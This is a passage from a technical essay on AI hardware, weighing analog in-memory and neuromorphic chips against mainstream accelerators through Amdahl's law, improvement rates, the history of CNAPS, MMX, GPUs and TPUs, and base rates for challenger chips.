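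For now, designers often trade efficiency for accuracy. Katti and colleagues report that IBM's HERMES performs 9.76 trillion operations per second per watt in its fast mode and 2.48 trillion in a more precise mode. The H100's peak rating of 5.65 trillion lies between the two.

### Attention and other work that stays digital

A language model also does arithmetic that involves no stored weights. In an operation called attention, it compares each new token with all the earlier ones, using lists of numbers (keys and values) that it calculated when it processed those earlier tokens. These numbers did not exist when the manufacturer or operator programmed the weights into the array, and the model adds more with every token. Karfakis and Gupta leave attention to digital circuits, as do Büchel and colleagues.

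CSIS's figure of over 90% for matrix multiplication includes multiplications that belong to attention, so p is lower for the weights alone. Take a model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide. For every new token, attention takes about 262,000 multiply-accumulates per earlier token. After 30,000 tokens, the length of a short book, that is 8 billion, as many as the model's weights require. If every operation used the same energy, making arithmetic on the weights use no energy would then cut the total by at most a factor of 2. After 100,000 tokens, the limit would be a factor of 1.3.

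Keys and values also take up memory, usually in a store called the KV cache, which competes with the weights for space. Some newer memory devices can be rewritten easily enough to hold this cache in an analog array, according to *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026). But noise in the cache makes the model's predictions worse, most of all when it affects the first or most recent tokens. A design that protected just those tokens could keep most of the cache analog.

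### What recent chips have achieved

Efficiency figures for analog hardware can refer to a single array, a chip or a complete system. For a speech recognition chip that IBM presented in 2023, Narayanan and colleagues give 20 trillion operations per second per watt at the level of the array. The best result for a whole chip was 12.4, according to *Advanced Design for High-Performance and AI Chips*, a 2025 review. Even that figure does not describe a finished product. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* reports that the chip had no digital computing cores and lacked the working memory that a marketable version would need. The larger speech model in that paper, with 45 million weights, required five chips.

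IBM and Micron got the figure of 4.2 by measuring the circuit's power while it repeated a handful of matrix operations. At that speed, its errors were about as large as those of a digital circuit with 3-bit weights. The group tested it on image recognition with a network of 11 million weights, running everything except the main matrix operations in software. Accuracy fell from 96.39% to 95.96% on a test with 10 categories, and from 79.8% to 76.57% on one with 100.

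The same paper's comparison includes a digital in-memory circuit that reaches 62.84 trillion operations per second per watt with 8-bit weights. The circuit holds only about 130,000 weights, and the figure excludes the energy for reloading them, so it is not a complete solution for language models. But it shows that in-memory computing doesn't have to be analog, so makers of mainstream chips could adopt it without accepting analog noise.

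Language models are harder to run accurately on analog hardware, since an error in one token can affect all the later ones. In *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, IBM researchers ran a small model on one analog chip. The model reused 7.1 million distinct weights across 12 layers, and its average score on seven language tasks was 1.8% below the digital reference. Most studies of larger models use simulation. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* noted in March 2026 that earlier work on analog language models had covered only models with 1 to 3 billion weights.

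Büchel and colleagues simulated such models with noise taken from a real 64-core chip. The noise reduced the average score of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini from 70.0% to 62.0%. Training the model further with added noise raised the score to 66.2%. This extra training used 20 billion tokens and ran on 96 older Nvidia GPUs for about 230 hours.

Karfakis and Gupta's method avoids the retraining. It subtracts the average input, then mixes the channels so that no single channel carries very large values, and digital circuits undo both changes afterward. With perfect arithmetic the result would be identical, but the mixed numbers make better use of the array's limited range. In their simulation, one day after programming, the 14-billion-weight Phi-4 scored 27.0% without the method and 72.2% with it, against 74.4% on digital hardware. The method adds less than 1% to the number of operations, but it works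 less well for small language models.

In *Beyond Autoregression*, the largest hardware test, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a cluster of 16 analog chips for the matrix products that involve stored weights, and digital hardware for the rest. Llama-3-8B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.8% to 51.2%. The score of LLaDA, a diffusion language model of similar size, fell only from 70.2% to 62.8%. LLaDA starts with blanks and fills them in over many rounds, beginning with the words it gives the highest probability.

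| Model | Weights | Digital score | Analog score | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT (IBM's demonstration) | 7.1 million | Reference | 1.8% lower on average | Measured with the weights on one chip |
| Phi-3-mini (Büchel and colleagues) | Over 3 billion | 70.0% | 66.2% after retraining | Simulation with noise from a real chip |
| Llama-3-8B (Feng and colleagues) | 8 billion | 74.8% | 51.2% | Part measured on 16 chips, rest digital |
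| LLaDA-8B, 256 rounds (Feng and colleagues) | 8 billion | 70.2% | 62.8% | Part measured on 16 chips, rest digital |
| Phi-4 (Karfakis and Gupta) | 14 billion | 74.4% | 72.2% with mixed channels | Simulation |

The scores come from different tests, so the rows are not a ranking. The table shows fast progress in the size of the models researchers attempt, but no row gives the energy use of a complete system. Feng and colleagues report that LLaDA uses 1.59 joules for an answer that takes 2.81 seconds. That averages less than 0.6 watts, so the figure presumably leaves out most of the equipment around the analog arrays.

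### Why training is harder

Inference uses each weight in one multiply-accumulate per token. Training takes about three: one to calculate the output, one to pass the error backward, and one to work out how the weight should change. An array that holds the weights can do the first, and the second if engineers drive it from the other side. The third combines two sets of numbers that change constantly. If the array accelerates only the first two, the accelerated share of the work, p, is about two thirds by operation count, and the overall gain cannot exceed a factor of 3.

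Training also has to change the weights, which digital training does through a very large number of tiny adjustments that add up. Each memory cell in the IBM and Micron circuit has 16 target levels, so an adjustment much smaller than one level would be lost. The circuit must also erase a whole block of its flash memory before it can program new values cell by cell. That is acceptable for an operator who loads a model once and runs it for weeks, but not for training, which must update every weight many thousands of times.

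Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, accumulate the small adjustments until they are large enough to program. Working with Llama models of 1 and 8 billion weights, they leave the original weights unchanged and train only small additional matrices. This method adapts an existing model to a new task, so someone must first train that model.

Full learning on an analog chip has worked on a much smaller scale. The review *Hafnium-Based Ferroelectric Post-Moore Electronics* describes a chip that learned to recognize handwritten digits. Its accuracy on new examples rose from 8.4% to 92.3%, and it used 35 times less energy than a system with a digital accelerator. Power figures for learning chips need careful reading. In *A neuromorphic processor with on-chip learning for beyond-CMOS device integration*, the team measured power with the learning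 circuits switched off and without the memory devices that engineers intend to add later.

Büchel and colleagues, who work on analog chips at IBM and have an incentive to promote them, call the technology "rather unsuitable for training". For now, a developer with excellent analog chips for inference would still need conventional accelerators to train the model, and perhaps more of them than usual to make it tolerate noise.

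### Enlarging the accelerated share

Amdahl's law takes the task as given, but advocates of analog computing can fairly reply that designers can change p by changing the hardware and the task. Dense memory is the clearest example, because a chip that holds the entire model never has to fetch weights from outside. The advantage could be especially large for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, because flash memory stores the idle weights without using power. Büchel and colleagues cite an estimate that three-dimensional analog memory could run such models up to 1,000 times more efficiently than GPUs, but nobody has measured such a gain on a working system.

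A model can also be adapted while its main weights stay fixed. In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, Li, Ferro and colleagues (2026) keep the main weights in analog memory and put small, changeable matrices in digital circuits, which adds only about 4% overhead per layer. Attention may not have to stay digital either. In work published by the US standards institute NIST, Williams, Jin and Papp trained a language model around the behavior of light in a small resonator, then carried out the attention step by passing the model's data through the physical device.

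Optical computing offers a similar way to reduce conversion. *Multidimensional photonic computing* (Bente, Taheriniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip that passes signals directly from an optical stage to an analog electronic one and reportedly reduces energy use a thousandfold. The paper also lists two limitations: optical devices are large compared with transistors, and noise remains a challenge.

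LLaDA shows that changing the algorithm can make a model more tolerant of noise but also increase its energy use. Feng and colleagues attribute this tolerance to the order in which LLaDA finalizes words. An ordinary language model finalizes each word immediately, so a mistake influences everything after it, while LLaDA can leave an uncertain word blank until it has more context. When the researchers forced a smaller diffusion model to finalize a word in the first round, 83.5% of the subsequent output differed from the reference, compared with 26.5% when they waited until round 8. But more rounds take more energy. Going from 128 rounds to 512 raised LLaDA's score on the analog cluster from 50.3% to 71.2% and nearly quadrupled the energy per answer, from 0.80 to 3.15 joules. Changing the algorithm in this way both increases p and reduces s.

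By this formula, a chip can cut energy use tenfold only if everything it does not improve, plus everything it adds, uses less than 10% of the original energy. For the hundredfold cut that would help to hide a large cluster, the limit is 1%. No result above comes close to showing that for a large language model.

A convincing test would measure power at the supply of a complete machine running a current model, so that the result includes attention, memory, the network between chips and any reprogramming to correct for drift. The machine should match the digital version's answers on long texts as well as short ones, and keep doing so for weeks. The test should compare it with a current accelerator serving as many users as it efficiently can. To support a claim about training, the machine would also have to train a sizable model from scratch to the same quality.

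## How fast mainstream chips improve while a rival is developed

A challenger that passed such a test in the laboratory would still need years to reach buyers, who would then compare it with newer mainstream chips. Suppose the challenger is A times better today, whether in speed, energy use or performance per dollar, and the mainstream chip doubles on the same measure every T years. After D years of development, the challenger's lead is

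A / 2^(D/T)

AI accelerators currently double their performance per dollar about every 1.7 years. At that rate, leads of 10, 100 and 1,000 shrink as follows.

| Lead today | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 44 | 13 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 440 | 130 | 17 |

A value below 1 means the mainstream chip is ahead. Two years of development is quick even for a company with a finished design, but ten is realistic for a new kind of hardware. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) traces IBM's NorthPole to the lessons of a neuromorphic project that DARPA ran about a decade earlier.

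Buyers usually want a new chip to outperform mainstream ones, because switching means new software and often a small supplier. If they require a lead of at least M, the challenger has T × log₂(A/M) years to reach them. With M = 3 (an illustrative figure) and T = 1.7, a tenfold lead shrinks to threefold in about 3 years, a hundredfold lead in 8.6 and a thousandfold lead in 14.

The formula assumes that the challenger does not improve. If its makers can double its performance as often as the mainstream firms do, the lead never shrinks, but they would need a steady series of new chips and the money to pay for them. The formula also assumes that A comes from a comparison with a current chip, but many announcements use Nvidia's A100, from 2020, as the baseline. By late 2025 Nvidia's GB300 offered about 3.6 times as much peak performance per dollar as the A100, so a comparison with the older chip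 exaggerates the lead.

### The thousandfold lead of CNAPS

Hammerstrom put CNAPS at about 1,000 times the speed of the fastest workstation when it shipped in December 1991, yet customers had stopped buying it by 1996. He writes that desktop chips were doubling in performance every 18 to 24 months in the mid-1990s. Pinti and Grossetie (1995), in *Comparing The Performance Of Fifteen Processors Using The CPS Unit*, ran a neural-network test on 15 processors and found a 50-fold gain over ten years, or a doubling every 21 months. At these rates, desktop chips would have become 6 to 10 times faster in five years, so CNAPS should still have been 100 to 180 times as fast as its competition at the end of 1996. Desktop chips would have had to double in performance every six months to erase a thousandfold lead in five years through steady progress alone.

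Much of the discrepancy comes from the starting figure. CNAPS performed at most 1.2 billion multiply-accumulates per second by Hammerstrom's count, so a thousandfold lead implies that the fastest workstation performed 1.2 million. *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software* (Dongarra, 1993) measured how fast computers solved systems of linear equations, which mostly requires multiplying and adding. With carefully tuned programs, IBM's RS/6000 model 550 reached 70 million operations per second and Hewlett-Packard's 9000/750 reached 47 million. Dongarra counted multiplications and additions separately, so the IBM machine performed about 35 million multiply-accumulates per second, nearly 30 times what Hammerstrom's ratio implies.

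Dongarra's results date from March 1993, but the IBM machine was older. Tech Monitor's *IBM speeds up the clock on the RS/6000 model 550* reported that the machine was planned to be available in March 1991, nine months before CNAPS shipped. In a 1991 online discussion, *IBM 6000 vs HP 9000 series 700*, a user reported running important parts of a fluid dynamics program on the IBM machine at over 60 million operations per second.

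At its peak, CNAPS was therefore about 34 times as fast as a well-programmed model 550, or 46 times using the company's own peak figure of 1.6 billion. With an ordinary, untuned Fortran program, the IBM machine ran at only 26 million operations per second, which raises the ratio to between 92 and 123. The workstation used 64-bit numbers, which were far more precise than a neural network needed, and its base price of $130,000 was more than twice that of the cheapest CNAPS system. CNAPS was a remarkable machine for its price, but its speed advantage over the best workstations was well short of a thousandfold.

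The company's own comparisons suggest where such a large number could come from. McCartor's *Back Propagation Implementation on the Adaptive Solutions CNAPS Neurocomputer Chip* compared eight CNAPS chips with several supercomputers and a single workstation, a Sun 3. The Sun's speed, taken from DARPA's 1988 study, was 0.25 million connections per second, so one CNAPS chip came out nearly 5,000 times faster. Special hardware could also beat a stricter baseline. *SPERT-II* (Wawrzynek, Asanovic and colleagues, 1995) compared the Berkeley team's vector processor with workstation programs that the team had extensively optimized by hand, and still reported significant speed-ups.

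### From peak speed to a customer's program

McCartor's simulation of eight CNAPS chips reached 9.7 billion connections per second, about three quarters of their combined peak. The simulated network suited the hardware well, since its middle layer had 500 neurons and the chips together had 512 processors. Training was less efficient. Hammerstrom and Tahara (1991) reported in *CNAPS* that one chip trained NetTalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, in 6 seconds. It made 183 million weight updates per second, which is about a third of the chip's peak if each update takes roughly three multiply-accumulates.

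A similar calculation for the IBM workstation gives at most 12 million updates per second with tuned code and about 4 million without. CNAPS was therefore probably 16 to 42 times as fast on this task. If mainstream chips doubled in speed every 21 months, a 16-fold lead would have fallen to threefold in about four years, by early 1996. A 42-fold lead would have taken until 1998 to fall that far, and a real thousandfold lead until 2006.

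CNAPS ran less regular networks inefficiently. Paschke and Möller (1997), in *Simulation of Sparse Random Networks on a CNAPS SIMD Neurocomputer*, simulated networks in which each neuron connects to only a few others, as in the brain. CNAPS broadcast one value at a time to all its processors, and most of the processors didn't need each value. The simulation still ran considerably faster than on a workstation, but far below the chip's theoretical peak. The researchers had to write in assembly language, the chip's low-level code, to reach that speed.

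CNAPS also received its data through a bus only 8 bits wide, which delivered one byte per step, or 25 million bytes per second. That was enough if all 64 processors used each byte, as in a neural network layer. But an image filter that combines each pixel with its eight neighbors needs only nine multiply-accumulates per pixel, so at one pixel per step the chip could perform at most 225 million per second, a seventh of its peak. In Hammerstrom and Tahara's figures for image compression, 41 pictures per second at 512 by 512 pixels and 2 bytes per pixel would take up 86% of the bus.

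How much a neural network chip sped up a program also depended on the rest of the program. For one second of speech, Hammerstrom and Tahara allow 100 milliseconds for analyzing the sound and 23 milliseconds for classifying it with a neural network. An infinitely fast network would have made this program only 1.23 times faster. CNAPS was flexible enough to do the sound analysis as well, but a program usually had other parts that stayed on the host computer.

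The next table combines these estimates. Its last row assumes that CNAPS accelerated 80% of a customer's program, the share in Hammerstrom's example of a flexible chip.

| Basis of comparison | Lead of CNAPS |
|---|---|
| Hammerstrom's figure for 1991 | 1,000 |
| Peak speed against IBM's 1991 workstation | 34 to 123 |
| Training NetTalk | 16 to 42 |
| The same after five years of mainstream progress | 1.6 to 7.5 |
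| A whole program in 1996 | 1.4 to 3.3 |

These figures are rough. A customer with an ordinary PC would have seen a bigger advantage in 1991, since PCs were slower than the best workstations, but that advantage would probably have shrunk faster as PCs caught up. Still, the figures make the loss of customers unsurprising. Few customers will pay for an additional board and take the trouble to program it for a gain of 1.4 to 3.3 times when their next PC will be faster anyway.

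### Intel's MMX instructions

The next PC also had MMX, a set of 57 new instructions that competed directly with CNAPS. Intel's processors handled data in units of 32 or 64 bits, but sound and images mostly consist of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, which left much of each unit unused. MMX packed eight 8-bit or four 16-bit numbers into a 64-bit register and applied one operation to all of them at once. One instruction multiplied four pairs of 16-bit numbers and added neighboring products together, and these multiplications and additions make up most of the computation in a neural network layer.

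Peleg, Wilkie and Weiser explain in *Intel MMX for Multimedia PCs* (1997) that the processor could start an instruction that performs four 16-bit multiplications in every clock cycle. At 200 MHz, that is 800 million multiplications per second, the same peak that Hammerstrom and Tahara gave for CNAPS at 16-bit precision. With 8-bit inputs, CNAPS was still twice as fast. Intel (1997) priced the 200 MHz processor at $550 in bulk.

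Actual programs ran more slowly. According to Chulalongkorn University's *MMX instructions*, MMX cut the time for multiplying a list of 16 numbers by a 16-by-16 matrix from 4,236 clock cycles to 367. At 200 MHz, that raises the speed from about 12 million to about 140 million multiply-accumulates per second. This 11.5-fold gain would take about six years at a doubling every 21 months, but it came in one product generation. Jumps like this, which a smooth doubling time can hide, are a particular risk for a rival chip whose advantage depends on one operation.

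Amdahl's law limited MMX as well. Peleg and colleagues report gains of 50% to 100% for whole multimedia programs. Video decompression gained only 80%, because the program also spent time reading from the CD-ROM drive and writing to graphics memory. Image filtering, the kind of work CNAPS did for Photoshop users, gained 370%. MMX could succeed with smaller gains than CNAPS because it came inside a processor that customers were buying anyway and worked with their existing operating systems.

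Intel released the first MMX processors on January 8, 1997, after customers had begun to abandon CNAPS. Intel had announced the technology the year before, and Hammerstrom writes that this prospect made CNAPS less attractive to buyers. CNAPS had hardly changed. Hammerstrom had proposed wider buses, more memory and a faster clock, but Paschke and Möller noted in 1997 that nobody had yet made these improvements.

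### How fast accelerators improve now

The 1.7-year doubling time comes from Epoch AI, an AI research organization. It divided the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the money spent on them. After adjustment for inflation, performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36% to 66% a year, or a doubling every 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives 49%.

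Progress was uneven over these three years. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A challenger launched in early 2024 would have faced almost the same competition as in 2023, but one launched a year later would have competed with a much better chip. Progress has been steadier over the longer term. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the peak performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, which again means it doubled about every 1.7 years.

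Challengers more often promise to save energy. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, gives a rate that doubles efficiency about every 2.1 years, though the paper predates Blackwell. At this rate, a hundredfold energy saving takes about 14 years. Mainstream chips would then do the work of today's 25-megawatt cluster with 250 kilowatts. If such savings make large projects easy to hide, inspectors will face that problem even if no challenger succeeds, and a successful one would mainly make it arrive sooner.

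Peak figures leave out much of what determines the cost of running a model. Epoch AI warns that actual performance depends heavily on software, memory and the connections between chips. The prices users pay have fallen much faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year for frontier models. The paper attributes this to better hardware, better algorithms and economic forces, which presumably include competition between providers.

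If hardware contributed a factor of 1.49 a year, everything else contributed a factor of 3.4 to 6.7. This split is rough because the two studies measure different things. Only some of the remainder reduces a challenger's lead. A smaller model that gives equally good answers would also be cheaper to run on an analog chip, so it leaves the lead unchanged. Software that makes better use of a GPU's memory does reduce the lead, as does any algorithm that depends on operations the challenger handles badly.

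The hardware gains are also hard to divide precisely among their causes. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman finds that speed in a fixed 16-bit format rose by 36% a year. He attributes this to higher transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and designs specialized for AI, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. New number formats and tensor cores, the units in Nvidia's chips that multiply small matrices, added further gains.

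The gain from lower precision is easier to isolate. Epoch AI's figures multiply operations per second by bit length, so a chip that performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same rating. But if a model works as well with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, its user could get up to four times as many operations from the same peak rating. That is two doublings, or 3.4 years of progress at the current rate. A rival chip that runs at low precision should therefore be compared with a GPU running at low precision.

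Architecture increasingly matters for memory as well as arithmetic. Reuther and colleagues note that generative models more often multiply a matrix by a single list of numbers, which reuses each weight less and so needs more memory bandwidth. If memory improves more slowly than arithmetic, a chip's actual speed on these models will rise more slowly than its peak speed. This would help in-memory chips keep their lead on work for a single user.

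Mainstream firms can afford to work on all of these at once. In Epoch AI's data, spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The makers of DSPs and desktop processors had the same kind of advantage over Adaptive Solutions, on a much smaller scale.

### How mainstream chips absorb new ideas

Some of this improvement comes from features that challengers tried first. Hammerstrom traces this pattern back to the early microprocessors, which had no room for functions such as floating-point arithmetic, so other firms or product lines supplied them on separate chips. As transistors shrank, manufacturers moved many of these functions into the main processor.

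Hammerstrom estimates that short whole numbers, and the spare processors they made practical, gave CNAPS almost six times the performance for the money. Intel's MMX added both short numbers and shared instructions to a standard processor. Peleg and colleagues mention that Sun and Hewlett-Packard had made similar additions to their workstation processors.

Low precision has since become standard for neural networks. CNAPS could use weights of 16, 8 or even 1 bit, and in 1-bit mode each processor handled eight connections per step. Hammerstrom and Tahara reported that NetTalk learned about as well with 16-bit integers as with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Today's accelerators commonly run models at 16 or 8 bits, and Reuther and colleagues report that Nvidia and AMD have recently added 6-bit and 4-bit formats.

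Other parts of the 1990s designs have become common too. According to Computer Architecture Today, modern accelerators share adjustable precision and systolic arrays (processor grids like MANTRA I's) with the older neural-network chips. An earlier edition of the Lincoln survey, *Survey of Machine Learning Accelerators* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2020), identifies data reuse, the principle behind SYNAPSE-1, as something accelerators can exploit in neural networks' matrix calculations.

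Today's designers may have copied those chips, or they may have arrived at the same solutions independently because they needed to multiply large matrices. Either way, a challenger cannot count on keeping an advantage that another company can reproduce in digital CMOS.

Challengers sometimes also move toward the mainstream. IBM's neuromorphic TrueNorth, which came out of the DARPA project, computed with digital spikes. Its successor, NorthPole, does digital arithmetic on 8-, 4- and 2-bit numbers, formats familiar from other accelerators. NorthPole still keeps memory close to its processors, but makers of digital chips can adopt that idea too, as the digital in-memory circuits described earlier show.

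An advantage that depends on a new physical device, such as an analog memory cell or an optical component, is harder for a mainstream firm to adopt, because the firm would have to change its manufacturing or buy the device from someone else. Analog and optical challengers are therefore better protected than CNAPS was, but the new devices also make their chips harder to produce.

Absorption is fairly reassuring for compute governance. If Nvidia adopts a challenger's best idea, the improvement comes in chips from a supplier and factories that governments already watch, so it does not create a separate supply chain. It may still weaken control by reducing the number of chips a project needs.

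### What if progress slows?

The strongest reason to distrust the first table is that T may grow. In 2020 Reuther and colleagues wrote that Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) had ended, along with the trends in clock speed and in instructions per joule, but that specialized chips were still advancing. The 37-fold gain from the P100 to the GB300 spans the period when those trends supposedly ended, so the slowdown in general computing has not yet brought a comparable slowdown in accelerators.

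Improvement could still slow. Higher transistor counts contributed to past gains, and if new process nodes offer smaller improvements, designers will have to find more of the gain elsewhere. Further gains from lower precision are clearly limited, since going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings and only two more remain before a number has a single bit. In 2020 Reuther and colleagues called it an open question whether 4, 2 or 1 bits were enough for neural networks. If precision could go no lower, the gains users see would slow more than Epoch AI's measure, which mostly excludes gains from lower precision.

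Electricity is another constraint. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, and that the largest data centers are approaching a gigawatt. If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, each year's new chips need about 1.8 times as much electricity as the previous year's. Buyers who cannot get that much will care less about a chip's price and more about its energy efficiency, where mainstream chips improve more slowly and challengers claim their largest advantages.

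The table below gives the remaining lead for several doubling times. For a thousandfold lead, multiply the hundredfold figures by ten.

| Doubling time T | Tenfold lead after 5 years | Tenfold lead after 10 years | Hundredfold lead after 5 years | Hundredfold lead after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years (performance per dollar) | 1.3 | 0.17 | 13 | 1.7 |
| 2.1 years (energy efficiency) | 1.9 | 0.37 | 19 | 3.7 |
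| 3 years | 3.2 | 1.0 | 32 | 9.9 |
| 5 years | 5.0 | 2.5 | 50 | 25 |

A longer doubling time T helps long projects most. After ten years of development, a hundredfold lead nearly disappears at the current rate but remains very valuable if mainstream chips double only every five years. A tenfold lead is fragile in most cases. These figures assume a lead on the whole task, so a slowdown doesn't help a chip whose overall gain is only twofold because of Amdahl's law. Weaker process nodes would also hurt a digital challenger, whereas an analog or optical one might depend on them less.

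The rate also depends on which chips a buyer is allowed to purchase. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down to meet American export rules, offered about 0.31 times the H100's performance per dollar in early 2024 and 0.32 times in late 2025. By then the GB300 offered 2.32 times, about seven times as much as the H20. Chinese buyers could also buy domestic chips, but Reuther and colleagues write that Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C kept the core design of the original 910 while production moved from TSMC to the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. A rival chip may therefore face weaker and more slowly improving competition in China than in an open market.

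## What base rate the record supports

A base rate is the share of similar past cases that had a given outcome, and forecasters use it as a starting estimate for a new case. For a new challenger to the mainstream chip, the neural-network chips of the 1990s suggest a base rate of success near zero. But that figure depends on which past cases are counted, and even if each chip is unlikely to succeed, the chance that one of many does can be considerable.

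A chip counts as a success here if many developers used it to train or run neural networks. By this standard, Synaptics's touch pads and IBM's ZISC weren't successes, although both found buyers.

### Which chips count as similar cases

Zero successes in any number of cases gives a rate of zero, which is too confident for a forecast. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After s successes in n cases, it puts the chance that the next case succeeds at

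(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule follows from assuming that, before any evidence, every success rate between 0 and 100% was equally likely. The table applies the rule to several classes of chips. The counts are approximate because nobody has compiled a complete list.

| Class of cases | Successes | Chance for the next chip |
|---|---|---|
| Analog and neuromorphic chips | 0 of 6 | 12.5% |
| Neural-network chips of 1986 to 1996 | 0 of 20 | 4.5% |
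| The same 20 chips plus Google's TPU | 1 of 21 | 8.7% |
| All challengers to the processor of the day | 3 of 25 | 15% |

The six analog and neuromorphic cases are Intel's ETANN, two partly analog chips from Bell Labs, and three more recent neuromorphic designs: IBM's TrueNorth, Intel's Loihi and the University of Manchester's SpiNNaker. The estimate based on these six cases is higher than 4.5% only because six failures are weaker evidence than 20, not because analog chips did better.

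Yann LeCun, who worked at Bell Labs, recalls in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) that one of the lab's chips, ANNA, read handwritten digits about 500 times faster than the best workstations of the time. AT&T came close to using the lab's chips to read envelopes and bank checks, then chose software on ordinary digital signal processors. LeCun concludes that exotic technology is hard to bring to market and that the performance of the whole system matters more than raw speed.

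ANNA's lead may also have been smaller than 500-fold. The chip took about a millisecond to run a network with 130,000 connections. That is 130 million connections per second, or about 3% of its peak. LeCun puts a typical workstation of the period at 10 million floating-point operations per second. If half of those were multiplications, ANNA was about 26 times as fast. Workstations rarely reached their rated speed, so the real gap was probably wider, but the thousandfold lead of CNAPS was calculated in a similar way.

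Even the narrow class includes both digital and analog chips. Furber (2023), in *Digital neuromorphic technology*, points out that digital neuromorphic chips can use the newest process nodes and behave the same way every time, while analog ones have an intrinsic energy advantage. *BrainFreeze* compares two analog systems, both made at 180 nanometers, with three digital ones, the most advanced of which was made at 14. Because Loihi is digital, it never had the ETANN's trouble with temperature and voltage, and its fate is weak evidence about analog chips.

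The class of all neural-network chips had no successes until 2015, when Google put its tensor processing unit (TPU) into service. The widest class adds GPUs and DSPs as successes. It also adds two failures that *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes: the Connection Machine, whose maker went bankrupt after its DARPA funding ended, and Japan's Fifth Generation project. This class is the least reliable of the four because successes like GPUs are well known, while many failed challengers left little trace. A full list would probably lower the 15%.

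A base rate of 8.7% is a reasonable starting point for a new digital accelerator. An analog or optical chip has to attract the same buyers and also overcome noise and drift, so its chances are probably lower. Six cases are too few to measure the difference.

### Why GPUs and TPUs succeeded

GPUs began as chips for drawing images. In *Neuromorphic Engineering*, Mead (2022) credits the games market with driving their development for many years, because games depend on fast interaction. By the time researchers tried neural networks on them in the 2000s, gamers had already paid for several generations of design and for mass production.

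In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a student in Geoffrey Hinton's group at Toronto, entered a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. He trained his network, later called AlexNet, on two gaming GPUs, and each training run took about six days. The correct label was missing from its first five guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. Hooker also gives an example from the same period, in which Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats, and a year later other researchers did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

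LeCun attributes the GPU's success to wide availability, generality, programmability and good software. He adds that the Toronto group published its code and that within two years almost everyone in computer vision was using networks of this kind. CNAPS was also programmable and had a second market in Photoshop cards, but it sold in small numbers and was hard to program to run at full speed.

Google built the TPU for its own use and had no outside market for it. Mead relates that Google's engineers worried about the cost of running neural networks for speech recognition. If people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have had to double its number of data centers. The company began designing the chip in 2013 and had it running two years later. On inference, it performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per unit of energy as Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs of the same generation.

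Google did not have to persuade outsiders to rewrite their programs for an unfamiliar chip, and it also developed TensorFlow, one of the most widely used software libraries for neural networks. Its chip combined a processor grid like MANTRA I's with short integers like those CNAPS used, so the design would have looked familiar in 1993. The ideas behind the 1990s chips were evidently sound, and they could be worth the money to a buyer with a large enough problem.

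Two winners are too few to prove which of these advantages matters most, and it is easy to find causes in hindsight. Still, neuromorphic engineers had reached a similar view of the importance of volume by 2013. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* observed that commercial markets had driven progress in digital processors, and urged the field to get its technology into commercial products so that markets could drive its progress too.

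A chip's success also reinforces itself, because researchers tend to develop ideas that run well on the machines they have. A new chip is therefore judged on workloads that partly evolved to suit its competitor. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" to describe how a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her example is the capsule network, a computer vision design that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs.

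### Neuromorphic chips since 2010

TrueNorth was IBM's first large neuromorphic chip. In the company's best-known demonstration, in 2014, it picked out people, cyclists and vehicles in street video while using less than a tenth of a watt. According to *BrainFreeze*, each connection had only 1 bit of precision and the chip could not learn while running. In TweakTown's *IBM unveils NorthPole AI chip is 4000x faster than TrueNorth*, project leader Dharmendra Modha says TrueNorth's successor, NorthPole, can't run GPT-4 and is "only for inferencing".

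NorthPole has since advanced from a single server to a full rack. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy et al., 2025) describes a rack of 288 cards in 18 servers that uses 30 kilowatts and needs only air cooling. The rack can run three copies of a language model with 8 billion weights. Each copy serves 28 users at once and gives each user a new token every 2.8 milliseconds.

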